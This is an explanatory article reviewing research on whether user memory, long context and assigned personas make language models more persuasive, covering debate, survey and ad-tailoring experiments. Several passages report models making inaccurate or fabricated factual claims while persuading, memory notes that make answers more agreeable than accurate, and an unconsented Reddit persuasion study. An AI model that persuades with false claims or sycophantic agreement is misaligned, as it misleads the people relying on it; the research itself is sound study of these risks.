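# How memory, context and assigned personality affect the persuasiveness of language models

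## What are memory, context and a persona in a language model, and how is persuasion measured?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on language models that their makers have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. People ask these assistants for advice on health, money, work and politics, so it matters whether the answers change what they believe and do. Much of the recent research on this influence is about three things that companies now build into their assistants: facts about the user, a long record of past conversations, and a personality.

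Companies mostly supply memory, context and a persona as extra text, which the software places in front of the user's question. They therefore don't normally need a different model for each user.

### Tokens, the context window and the system prompt

A model processes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. An English word averages roughly one and a third tokens. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. An old conversation outside the window has no effect on the answer.

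The context windows of recent leading models exceed one million tokens, according to *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026). For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges in that study took their everyday questions to a chatbot, averaging 90 queries and 34,416 tokens each. At that rate, a million-token window would hold more than a year of conversation. The heaviest user, who reached 116,129 tokens, would fill it in about four months, and anyone who pastes in long documents would fill it sooner.

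The system prompt is a block of instructions that a developer puts before the user's first message. Users of a finished product usually do not see it. OpenAI's *Shaping your agent's personality* describes it as the place to set an assistant's tone, level of detail and style of response. Developers can also put facts about the user there.

### How a memory system carries a fact forward

A language model retains nothing from a conversation after it ends. If an assistant seems to remember someone, other software has saved text and put it back into the prompt. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) divides this process into extraction, retrieval and formatting, with the saved text stored between extraction and retrieval.

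Ines asks an assistant for a slow-cooker recipe and mentions that it has to be ready at seven in the morning because she is a nurse and works nights. In a step called extraction, the memory software passes the conversation to a language model with an instruction to write down whatever is worth keeping, and the model produces a short note: "User is a nurse and works night shifts." The note leaves out the recipe and the assistant's replies.

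The software then saves the note under Ines's account. Of the three commercial memory systems that Bensal and colleagues tested, Mem0 keeps notes as plain text, Zep links them in a graph, and MemOS adds details such as the period when a fact is true.

Three weeks later Ines asks whether she should vote for a city tax that would pay for more buses. In a step called retrieval, the software compares her question with the stored notes and picks out the ones that look relevant. It would probably choose the note about her night shifts, since they affect when she travels, but not one about her cat. Finally the software inserts the chosen notes into the prompt, often as a short list above the question. Because the prompt now includes the fact that Ines works nights, the model may well answer with an argument about buses at five in the morning.

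That answer is an example of personalization, which means adapting what a model says to information about the user. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) study a narrower version that they call contextualization, in which the argument stays the same and the assistant only explains it in terms that fit the reader's background, such as a job or a hobby.

A developer could also skip the notes and keep the whole conversation history in the window. The software would then place every earlier message, from Ines and from the assistant, before the question about the tax. Nothing would be lost, but the model would have to process the whole history for each new answer, which takes time and money, and the remark about night shifts would be one among thousands.

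The difference in volume is large even for short chats. Bensal and colleagues gave Mem0, MemOS and Zep invented conversations of up to four turns per speaker, in which the user defended a questionable moral view. For each conversation, Mem0 returned an average of 1.3 notes, or about 47 tokens, while MemOS returned 2.5 notes and Zep 3.8. Notes this short tend to keep the user's claim but lose the assistant's correction, which can make later answers more agreeable than accurate.

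Many products use something between the two, a memory profile, which is a summary of facts about a user drawn from earlier conversations and inserted into later ones. Jain and colleagues tested profiles and full histories separately and found that the same model could respond differently to each. A result about "memory" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind the experimenters used.

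### What the main assistants store

OpenAI introduced memory in April 2024 as a list of notes, which ChatGPT wrote mainly when a user asked it to remember something. A year later, the company added a background process that builds a picture of the user from many past chats without being asked. OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced a stronger version in June 2026 that also revises facts as time passes. For example, a note that someone is going to Singapore in July later becomes a note that they went.

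The material can come from outside the current chat. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, user-written instructions, files, and connected apps such as Gmail as sources, depending on the plan and region. ChatGPT does not keep every detail or search the history for every reply. Users can read and correct a summary of what it has stored, but OpenAI warns that the summary is incomplete and that the sources shown under an answer may not include everything that shaped it. Users therefore cannot fully check which personal facts ChatGPT used for a particular piece of advice.

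Claude saves memory as separate topics during the conversation, and users can open, edit or delete each one. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, these topics typically cover the user's role and projects, the people and places in their life, and how they like to communicate. Memory is on by default for individual plans, but it leaves out health, race, religion, politics, gender identity and similar subjects unless the user switches them on. Claude never saves some items to memory, including government ID numbers and criminal history.

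The default on politics matters here because many persuasion experiments tailor arguments to facts about a person's politics. A model can still infer those facts, however. Jain and colleagues had two models infer each student's political views from the two weeks of chats, then asked the students to rate the inferences. The students found them at least somewhat accurate in 45 percent of cases for Claude Sonnet 4 and 71 percent for GPT-4.1 Mini.

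Gemini can draw on a lot of other data that Google holds. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, announced in January that users could connect Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search to the assistant. Google also lists Calendar, Drive and Maps as services Gemini can use. Users choose which services to connect, and they can add facts by hand, such as "Remember that I don't own a car," an example from Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. In November 2026 Google began to release a summary page that sorts what Gemini has stored into background, relationships, work, interests and preferences. Officially, only US adults with a paid plan can open it, but Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, found it working on a free account outside the US.

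### Personas, warmth and the Big Five

A persona is a character, role or set of personality traits that developers get a model to express. The simplest way to create one is to write a line in the system prompt, such as "You are a patient schoolteacher", but developers can also train the model further or adjust its internal workings. The word describes how the text comes across and does not imply that the model has a character as a person does.

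ChatGPT has the most explicit style menu of the three assistants, offering Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical besides its default. OpenAI says the choice affects how ChatGPT communicates but not its abilities or safety rules. Since December 2025, users have also been able to turn individual characteristics up or down, as Engadget reported in *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* gives the example of a request for job interview tips, where the warmer reply begins "You've got this" and the less warm one begins by listing company research and practiced answers. Gemini users can write their own instructions, and Claude's memory includes the user's preferred way of communicating.

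Memory and personality can also conflict. OpenAI notes that if a ChatGPT user picks the Quirky personality but has a saved memory asking for serious replies, the memory may override the personality.

Psychologists most often describe personality with the Big Five, a set of five dimensions which they measure by questionnaire. Openness is curiosity about new ideas and experiences, and conscientiousness is a tendency to be organized and reliable. Extraversion covers sociability and energy, agreeableness covers kindness and cooperation, and neuroticism is a tendency toward worry and low mood. Persuasion researchers may use the Big Five to assign the model a persona, such as an extraverted one, or they may measure a trait like extraversion in the user and have the model tailor its messages to it.

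Experimenters also often vary warmth, which is not one of the five. It means friendliness and care in a model's manner, as distinct from competence. The warm assistant in Yazan and colleagues' study opened with praise such as "Great question" and added emojis, while the neutral one gave the same arguments without them. This is a rather superficial kind of warmth, and the results may not apply to an assistant that is friendly in subtler ways.

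### How researchers measure persuasion

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Rogiers, Noels and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the early research, uses a standard definition of persuasive communication: any message intended to shape, reinforce or change other people's responses. Experiments mostly ignore intention and measure the change in attitude after a message or conversation.

Persuasion differs from manipulation, which works by deception, exploiting a weakness, or other means people would object to if they noticed them. An attitude scale cannot distinguish the two, because a sound argument and a false one can both shift someone's rating by eight points.

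The usual procedure is to ask people how far they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after they talk to the model. A change between the two answers is not enough, because people also shift for other reasons, such as the day's news or simply having to answer twice. Researchers therefore assign some participants at random to a control group, which does not receive the persuasive message. The persuasion effect is what remains after subtracting the control group's change:

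persuasion effect = (after − before, conversation group) − (after − before, control group)

Some studies report the share of participants who hold a view instead of an average on a scale. If support for the bus tax rises from 40 to 46 percent, it has risen by six percentage points.

The meaning of a result depends on what the control group does. If the control group talks to the model about an unrelated topic, such as cooking, the comparison measures the effect of the whole persuasive conversation. To measure what personalization adds, researchers need another group that hears the same case from an assistant with no personal details about them. Yazan and colleagues criticize earlier work on this point. When every persuasive conversation in an experiment is personalized, researchers may attribute to personalization an effect that the arguments would have had anyway.

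A simpler method is to ask people how convincing they found the model, which measures its perceived persuasiveness. These ratings can be badly misleading. Suppose that 200 people start with an average support of 50 for the bus tax. Half talk to a charming assistant that argues for it, and the other half talk to the same assistant about cooking. Afterwards, everyone's support has risen by 3 points, perhaps because the buses ran late that week. The first group rates the assistant 6 out of 7 for convincingness, yet the persuasion effect is zero. People may have been rating how well it wrote or how pleasant it was.

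Messages can also be more persuasive than their ratings suggest. Rogiers and colleagues cite work by Karinshak and others on vaccination messages, in which participants rated messages less favorably when they were labeled as AI-written, even though the AI messages were more persuasive.

Researchers also measure perceived trustworthiness by asking people to report it. Yazan and colleagues used 7-point agreement scales for two kinds of trust. Competent trust is confidence in the assistant's ability, and emotional trust is the feeling that it is safe to depend on. The two shared 60 percent of their variation, so it is hard to attribute an effect to only one of them. Participants answered these questions after making their decision, so the study cannot show that the trust came first, and following the assistant may have led some of them to report more trust.

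Reliance means following a model's advice in a decision. In the same experiment, 407 people in the United Kingdom read about a fictional city planning flood barriers. Experts recommended setting aside a risk budget for the project. An assistant then presented arguments against the experts' assessment. Before and after the chat, participants rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100 and chose whether to approve the budget. The researchers counted a fall in confidence as persuasion and a switch from approval to rejection as reliance.

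These two measures can give different results. A participant whose confidence drops from 80 to 65 may still approve the budget, while another whose confidence drops from 52 to 48 may switch. The scenario had no correct answer, so a switch does not mean that someone made a mistake. The decision also had no consequences for the participants, so it is weaker evidence than a real action, such as donating money. Other studies ask what people intend to do, which is even weaker evidence.

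A manipulation check tests whether participants noticed the trait or tailoring, which researchers need to know before interpreting any of these results. Participants in the flood study rated the warm assistants as warmer than the neutral ones, but they still gave the neutral ones 4.49 out of 7 for warmth, so the study compared fairly friendly assistants with friendlier ones.

Sample size also limits how small an effect an experiment can detect. The flood study reports an estimated 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of warmth or contextualization alone if that effect was about nine or ten points on the confidence scale. A study of this size would usually miss an effect of two or three points, so a finding of "no significant difference" does not rule out a small effect.

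## Does knowing about the user make a model more persuasive in conversation?

Knowing about the user makes a model slightly more persuasive. In the largest experiment on the question, a conversation with a chatbot moved people's political opinions by an average of 8.5 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers gave the chatbot information about the person, the average rose by 0.43 points. The best-known number from a smaller, more widely quoted experiment compares a language model with human debaters. It suggests a much bigger advantage, but it measures more than the effect of personal information.

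Knowing about the user could plausibly have a large effect or a small one. A model with a note that Ines works nights can tailor its case for the bus tax to her shifts. But she may well mention them herself once the conversation turns to buses, and a model without a profile can then make the same argument. A profile only helps with things that people don't reveal as they talk. Early in 2025, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* suggested that tailoring might still help more in a conversation than in a single written message, where it had seemed to offer little.

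### GPT-4 against human debaters

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports a widely quoted experiment. Between December 2023 and April 2024, 900 adults in the United States took part in short written debates on a website. They came from Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Each person first filled in a survey on gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The software then matched them at random with another participant or with OpenAI's GPT-4.

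The opponent was either a human or GPT-4, and in half of the debates could also see the participant's survey answers. This made four kinds of debate, with 150 of each. When GPT-4 had the answers, it was instructed to use them "astutely" to make its arguments more convincing.

The topics were 30 American political and social questions, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Participants had four minutes for an opening statement, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. The software assigned sides at random, so some people argued for a view they did not hold.

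Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. For those who argued in favor, the researchers subtracted each rating from 6, so that a higher number always meant a view closer to the opponent's. For example, someone who argued for school uniforms and went from 4 to 3 counts as going from 2 to 3, one point toward the opponent.

In the published result, people who debated GPT-4 with a profile of them had 81.2 percent higher odds of ending at a higher level of agreement with their opponent than people who debated a human without one. The 95 percent confidence interval, which expresses the uncertainty from sampling, runs from 26.0 to 160.7 percent.

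Odds are easy to mistake for probabilities. If GPT-4 and the humans had been equally persuasive, the odds of GPT-4 coming out ahead would have been 1 to 1, a 50 percent chance. An increase of 81.2 percent makes them 1.812 to 1, and the chance is then:

1.812 / (1.812 + 1) = 0.644

When GPT-4 with a profile and a human debater were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4 percent of the time. This does not mean that GPT-4 changed the minds of 64 percent of people, or that it persuaded 81 percent more people than the humans did. Suppose that 30 percent of those who debated a human ended up agreeing with their opponent. Their odds of agreeing would be 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. Multiplying these odds by 1.812 gives 0.78, or a probability of 44 percent. The share who agreed would therefore be 14 percentage points higher with GPT-4 as the opponent, which is still a large effect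 for a ten-minute debate.

Salvi and colleagues also give the result as an average. GPT-4 with a profile moved people 0.36 points further toward its side on the five-point scale than a human without one (0.12 to 0.60). Some of that gap exists because people in all the other conditions tended to drift toward the side they had been told to argue. Defending a position may have made them more attached to it.

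### What the profile itself added

The 81.2 percent figure compares GPT-4 with a profile to humans without one, so it combines the effect of the profile with the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4. Compared with humans without a profile, GPT-4 without one had 21.9 percent higher odds (−16.2 to +77.3 percent), and humans with one had 15.7 percent lower odds (−42.2 to +23.0 percent). Neither difference is statistically significant. The humans had to read the profile and think of a use for it within the same few minutes, so their result is weak evidence of what a well-prepared human could do.

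GPT-4 with a profile had roughly 49 percent higher odds than GPT-4 without one (1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49), which corresponds to a 60 percent chance of being the more persuasive of the two. That would be a substantial benefit, but the confidence interval runs from 2.9 percent lower odds to 127.6 percent higher odds, so the profile may not have helped.

The original article reported this difference as statistically significant because of a calculation error, which gave a P value of 0.04. (A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the profile had no effect, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05.) In their September 2026 *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues changed the value to 0.07 and withdrew the claim that GPT-4 with personal information strongly outperforms GPT-4 without it. They now say that this comparison alone cannot establish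 an advantage for personalization, probably because each condition had too few debates.

It is also unclear how the profile would have helped. Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 argued in a very similar style with and without personal information. They suspect that GPT-4 raised different issues with different people, but they did not test this.

Later researchers have often misread the result. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) describe the 64.4 percent as GPT-4's success rate and the 81.2 percent as an increase in the probability of persuasion due to personalization, and they used the second figure to decide how many participants their own experiment needed. Slightly different numbers also circulate because Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) reported 81.7 percent from the first 820 participants in *On the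 Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*.

Other experiments have a similar problem with their comparisons. In *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025), 33 people debated several versions of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The most successful version had a 51 percent chance of moving people toward its side, compared with 32 percent for an argument written by a human. But this version used the person's demographics and Big Five scores, and it also made up statistics. Unlike the human text, it could argue back and forth. Any of these could explain the difference, and 33 people are too few to separate their effects.

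### The largest test

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) made the direct comparison with far more people in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. The team included researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute. In three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. The total of 76,977 participants counts some people more than once; 42,357 different people took part.

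Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned whether the model received personal information about the participant, so the two groups otherwise talked to the same models with the same instructions. Before the conversation, participants explained their view in their own words and rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100. The model then argued for that position over two to ten turns, and participants rated their agreement again afterward. Conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average.

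They tried three ways of using the information:

- **Adding it to the prompt.** The model received the person's starting score and their written explanation. In the largest test of this method, which used GPT-4o, it added 0.62 points to the persuasion effect (0.23 to 1.01). Two smaller tests found almost nothing: 0.06 points for openly available models (−0.54 to 0.66) and −0.06 points for models as their developers had released them (−0.77 to 0.65).
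- **Fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples.** The models learned from about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. Around half of these came with the person's score and explanation and nine more facts, including age, party, political knowledge and trust in AI. For models with this training alone, personal information added 0.02 points (−0.81 to 0.85).
- **Choosing replies with a reward model, which is a second model that scores possible answers.** At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted persuasiveness. Giving the reward model the same personal facts added 0.89 points for two open Llama models (0.02 to 1.77), and 0.94 points if those models had also been through fine-tuning (0.06 to 1.81). For the leading commercial models, the gains were 0.78 points in one experiment (−0.60 to 2.17) and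 0.35 in another (−0.32 to 1.01).

The average effect across all the methods and experiments is 0.43 points, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64. This excludes zero, so personal information seems to help. But it makes the conversation only about 5 percent more persuasive, and none of the individual estimates reaches a full point. If average support for the bus tax started at 50, an ordinary persuasive conversation would raise it to 58.5, and one with personal information would raise it to 58.9.

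This is the best available answer, because only the personal information differs between the groups and the sample is large enough to detect an effect of half a point. It is consistent with the debate experiment, whose wide interval includes an effect this small.

The benefit may be so small because people differ little in which arguments persuade them. Personalization can only help if they do differ. If the argument that works best on a nurse is also close to the best one for a retired teacher, knowing which of them is reading adds little. Hackenburg and colleagues interpret their result as support for this view. Another possibility is that the models without personal information soon picked up enough about the user from the conversation, though the experiments did not test this directly.

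The information was also limited to a short questionnaire and a written explanation, much less than an assistant could gather over months of use, so the result may not carry over to a detailed memory. But the written explanation would be especially useful to a persuader, since it gives the person's reasons for their view on the issue under discussion.

### Training, prompts and model size

Hackenburg and colleagues tested several other ways to make a model more persuasive, and most had larger effects. Post-training, which includes fine-tuning and the use of a reward model, is any training after a model has learned from its initial mass of text.

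| Change | Added persuasion, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal information | 0.43 (0.22 to 0.64) |
| Reward model, commercial models | 0.63 (0.21 to 1.05) |
| Ten times more computing power in initial training | 1.59 (1.07 to 2.13) |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.29 (1.84 to 2.75) |
| Reward model, open Llama models | 2.32 (1.89 to 2.75) |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 (2.91 to 4.09) |

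According to the paper's summary, post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent and prompting by as much as 27 percent. The 51 percent matches the result for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, whose effect rose from 5.93 to 8.97 points when a reward model chose its replies. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) point out in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, an earlier version of the paper, that this made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger and more expensive model. The 27 percent comes from a prompt telling models to concentrate on facts and evidence, which produced an effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a prompt that only told them to be as persuasive as they could.

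These percentages are best cases, while the 5 percent for personalization is an average, so comparing them exaggerates the difference. The best single result for personalization, 0.94 points, is an improvement of roughly 10 percent, still far below 51 percent. But for the commercial models, which their developers had already trained extensively, the reward model added only 0.63 points on average. This is not much more than personal information added, and the two intervals overlap.

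Model size was more clearly related to persuasion among the open models, which the researchers had all trained for conversation in the same way. Among these models, ten times as much computing power in the initial training was associated with 1.83 more points of persuasion. Among commercial models there was no reliable relationship (0.32 points, interval −1.18 to 1.85). The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3, although both are probably much larger than GPT-4o.

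The difference in persuasive effect between the two versions of GPT-4o in the table is about eight times as large as the effect of personal information. The two versions are probably the same size, and OpenAI has not published what it changed in training. Someone worried about chatbots' influence would probably learn more from testing each new version than from checking whether it has access to a user profile.

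### Facts, true and false

The more persuasive models differed mainly in making more factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to count the checkable claims in each conversation, and confirmed on a sample that its counts were close to those of professional fact-checkers. Prompts that produced more claims were also more persuasive, by about 0.30 points for each extra claim (0.23 to 0.38). The number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness between all the conditions they tested, and 75 percent among commercial models.

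Two of the strategies in the comparison of prompts try to adapt to the listener. In moral reframing, the model links its position to the listener's own moral values. In deep canvassing, a technique from door-to-door campaigning, the model asks about the person's views and listens before it argues. Both did worse than telling the model to be persuasive, moral reframing by 0.78 points and deep canvassing by 1.53. In the last of the three experiments, conversations contained an average of 2.1 checkable claims with moral reframing and 2.4 with deep canvassing, compared with 21.8 with the prompt to use facts and evidence. Human campaigners may be better at these techniques than the models were, so the result doesn't show that the techniques fail in general.

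The evidence that facts caused the persuasion is good but not conclusive. The researchers randomly assigned the prompts, but not the number of claims. A prompt that asks for evidence may also make a model sound more confident or expert, which could itself persuade people. Across prompts, the correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, but the interval was wide (0.09 to 0.99).

A version of GPT-4o with web search, whose ratings largely agreed with those of human fact-checkers, rated 81 percent of the claims as more accurate than inaccurate. Accuracy fell when the models relied most heavily on facts. With the prompt to use facts and evidence, 62 percent of the claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 percent under the other prompts. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70 to 56 percent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 percent in another. The newer GPT-4o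 was more persuasive than the older one but about 12.5 percentage points less accurate.

The data do not support the idea that the models persuaded people by making things up. When the researchers told Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model, to use fabricated information, it made slightly more false claims than with the ordinary prompt to use facts. It was also 0.73 points less persuasive, though that difference could be due to chance. Inaccuracy looks more like a side effect of making many claims in a short time.

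Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the combined effect of the most persuasive model, prompt, training and use of personal information. The average shift was 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. In these conversations, the models made an average of 22.5 checkable claims, 30 percent of which were inaccurate.

### Conversations and single messages

The models were also more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word written argument, which some participants read instead of talking to a model. GPT-4o's written argument moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them by 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 3.6 points. Conversation added several times more than personal information about the participant did. A conversation lets a model respond to objections, but it also lets the model make more claims than fit into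 200 words, so the gain may not come from a better fit with the listener.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two US studies in which neither messages tailored to the reader nor interactive ones were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. These results agree fairly well with the British study on tailoring but differ on conversation. The British study's much larger sample gives stronger evidence on conversation, at least for opinions measured immediately afterwards.

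The advantage of conversation over a written argument had almost disappeared a month later. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the first experiment again and asked for their opinions on the same issue. Among those who answered, the effect of a nine-minute conversation with GPT-4o had fallen from 8.8 to 3.2 points, while the effect of reading a short written argument had fallen from 6.1 to 3.0. In a second set of conversations, on a wider range of issues, 42 percent of the original effect remained.

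### Elections

People's views on political issues may be easier to change than their loyalty to a candidate. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They found that these conversations, which lasted only three to five rounds, changed candidate preferences by more than video advertisements typically do. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

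These figures measure the effect of the whole conversation, so they do not show what knowing about the voter contributed. *AI can change political opinions* (Petrova, 2025), a news report on this work and the British experiments, attributes the influence in both to the number of facts presented rather than to tailored arguments. The facts also had similar weaknesses. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on the two papers, notes that the chatbots were less accurate when they supported right-wing positions. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which is often not the case outside an experiment (Nature Asia, 2025).

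### An experiment on Reddit without consent

The extended abstract *Can AI Change Your View?* describes a test of personalization on people who did not know they were in a study. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies to 1,061 posts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A person who reconsiders their view awards the reply a symbol called a delta.

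Some replies used only the text of the post. For others, a language model first looked through up to 100 of the author's earlier posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. Replies that used this information earned a delta 18.0 percent of the time, and those without it 16.8 percent. The intervals, 13 to 25 percent and 12 to 23 percent, overlap almost completely. Human replies earned a delta 2.7 percent of the time, but the AI had an advantage in this comparison because the software wrote 16 candidates for each post and published only the one that another model ranked highest.

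The members of the forum had not agreed to take part, or to have a model infer their ethnicity and politics. The university's ethics committee had approved the study, and the researchers planned to tell the forum only after the experiment ended. The results remain unpublished. They cover fewer than half of the posts because the researchers excluded 583 that had since been deleted. The gap of about one percentage point is in line with the small benefit in the British experiments, but with only 478 posts split among three kinds of reply, the study could easily have missed a difference several times as large.

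## When does tailoring a written message to its reader help?

A message tailored to its reader tends to be received better than one tailored to a different kind of person. Whether it is also received better than a good message written for everyone is much less clear. Researchers have disagreed about tailoring partly because they made different comparisons.

Suppose Ines, the nurse who works nights, gets a leaflet about the bus tax that stresses buses at five in the morning. A researcher could compare her reaction to it with her reaction to a leaflet for retired people about getting to the library in the afternoon. If the early-bus leaflet persuades her more, it may have appealed to her, or the library leaflet may have put her off. To find out whether knowing about Ines helps, the researcher also needs to compare the early-bus leaflet with one that makes the best general case for the tax.

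A profile of Ines might matter more for a leaflet than for a conversation, because the writer of a leaflet gets no replies to learn from.

### Messages matched to personality

In early 2024, two groups of researchers reported that messages did better when they matched the reader's personality. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) describes seven small experiments with 1,788 participants in total. GPT-3 and ChatGPT wrote advertisements and political appeals from very short prompts, such as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic."

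In the first experiment, 120 people saw pairs of iPhone ads, for example one for extraverts and one for introverts, and marked on a scale which was more effective. People who were one standard deviation more extraverted leaned 0.40 standard deviations further toward the ad for extraverts. The figure was 0.36 for openness and 0.29 for conscientiousness. In a repeat with 471 people, the effects were smaller, at 0.29 for extraversion, 0.16 for openness and 0.20 for conscientiousness. Agreeableness made no reliable difference in either experiment.

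The effects on people's willingness to spend or give money were weaker. In one experiment, 320 people each saw only one iPhone ad and one speech about climate change. They rated matching messages as more effective, but they were not reliably willing to pay more for the phone or give more to the politician.

Only the last of Matz and colleagues' seven experiments included generic ads, so, as they acknowledge, the other six can't show whether matching helps or mismatching hurts. For the last one, they invited back 297 earlier participants, whose personalities they already knew, and had ChatGPT write ads for each person's most pronounced trait. The tailored ad for a weekend in Rome scored 0.43 points higher than a generic one on a 7-point scale, and people said they would spend $117 more on the trip. The tailored ad for Nike sneakers scored 0.17 points higher, and people said they would pay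 about $5 more, but both sneaker differences could be due to chance.

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, studied political ads and a single personality trait, openness. They showed ten real Facebook ads to 440 people in the UK, and then to about 800 more. A language model had estimated how well each ad's text would suit people high in openness. An ad's rating fell by 0.07 to 0.08 points on a 5-point scale for each standard deviation increase in the distance between the reader's openness and the ad's estimated score.

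Simchon and colleagues then had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite ads for people high or low in openness. The effect shrank to a statistically insignificant 0.01 points for GPT-3 and to 0.03 points for ChatGPT. A reader whose openness differed from that of a ChatGPT ad by two standard deviations would therefore rate it only 0.06 points lower than a perfectly matched reader would.

They argue that small effects matter when an ad reaches many people, and estimate that going from a typical mismatch to a perfect match would persuade another 2,490 people in every 100,000. But this estimate counts anyone who rates an ad above the middle of the scale as persuaded. The experiments did not measure anyone's political views or include a generic ad for comparison.

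Telling people that a message has been tailored may not protect them from its influence. Matz and colleagues found no significant change when they told participants that an AI had written the ads for particular personalities. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) tested pop-up warnings on political ads in three studies, and the targeted ads still had a persuasive advantage.

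Later work suggests that the result depends heavily on the trait. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025; first reported in 2024), 400 Americans rated one-line ads for a phone, the Xphone. GPT-3.5 or a human had written each ad for people high in either openness or neuroticism. Readers whose personality matched GPT-3.5's openness ad rated their intention to buy at 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.69 for other readers. For its neuroticism ad, matching readers rated their intention lower than other readers did, at 3.77 compared with 4.15, but the difference was not significant. The experiment compares different people reading the same ad, so the openness result could also arise if open people like new phones more.

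When a model tailors a message, it may change the content as well as the style. Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, had GPT-4 write smartwatch ads for Chinese readers. The ad for people low in openness listed health data, calls and payments, while the ad for people high in openness called the watch "a timepiece of art" and said little about its functions. Among 189 readers, matching the message to the reader's personality had a reliable effect for only one of four combinations of trait and topic.

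Xu and colleagues then told GPT-4 to mention the same main features in every version. They found matching effects in nearly all conditions with 219 new readers, and most were between 0.32 and 0.45 standard deviations. A further experiment with 210 people and five other topics gave similar results. Keeping the content fixed probably helped, but they did not randomly assign readers to the fixed and free versions, so differences between the groups may have contributed.

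Some styles also suited a topic regardless of who was reading. Readers generally preferred an extraverted style for a music festival (by 0.65 to 0.74 standard deviations) and an agreeable one for disaster relief. An advertiser could use these preferences without knowing anything about the reader. These experiments also lacked a neutral version, so they show which of two styles a reader prefers but not whether tailoring beats ordinary text.

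### Tailored messages against a good generic one

The best-known negative result comes from *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024). The study collected ten facts about each of 8,587 Americans, including age, religion, occupation, party and ideology. GPT-4 then wrote messages of about 200 words, each arguing for a position on one of four issues. Participants received a message based on one to nine true facts about them, one based on false facts, a generic one, or, in the control group, no message.

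Participants then answered five questions that measured their attitudes toward the issue rather than their opinions of the message. Averaged over the four issues, the tailored messages moved support by 4.83 points and the generic ones by 6.20, a difference that is not statistically significant (P = 0.226). A rough interval calculated from the P value runs from 3.6 points worse to 0.9 points better for tailoring, so tailoring is unlikely to help by much more than one point.

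More information about the reader did not help much either. Each extra fact added an estimated 0.13 points, which could be due to chance. No single fact worked better than the others, not even party or ideology.

Hackenburg and Margetts offer several explanations. The best argument for a policy may depend little on who is reading it. Or GPT-4 may have been wrong about what particular groups believe, or it may have treated everyone in a group as its most typical member and so written messages that felt like stereotypes.

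Argyle and colleagues made the same comparison in two experiments in May 2024, one with 1,862 people on immigration and one with 1,819 on teachers' political views in the classroom. In each experiment, roughly 310 people read a generic message from GPT-4, and about as many read one tailored to their demographics and politics. GPT-4 argued against the views people already held. Both kinds of message moved attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 points compared with the control groups, and tailoring had no clear advantage.

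The researchers say they could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 to 2 points. They would therefore probably have missed a tailoring effect as small as the 0.43 points that personal information added in the British conversation experiments.

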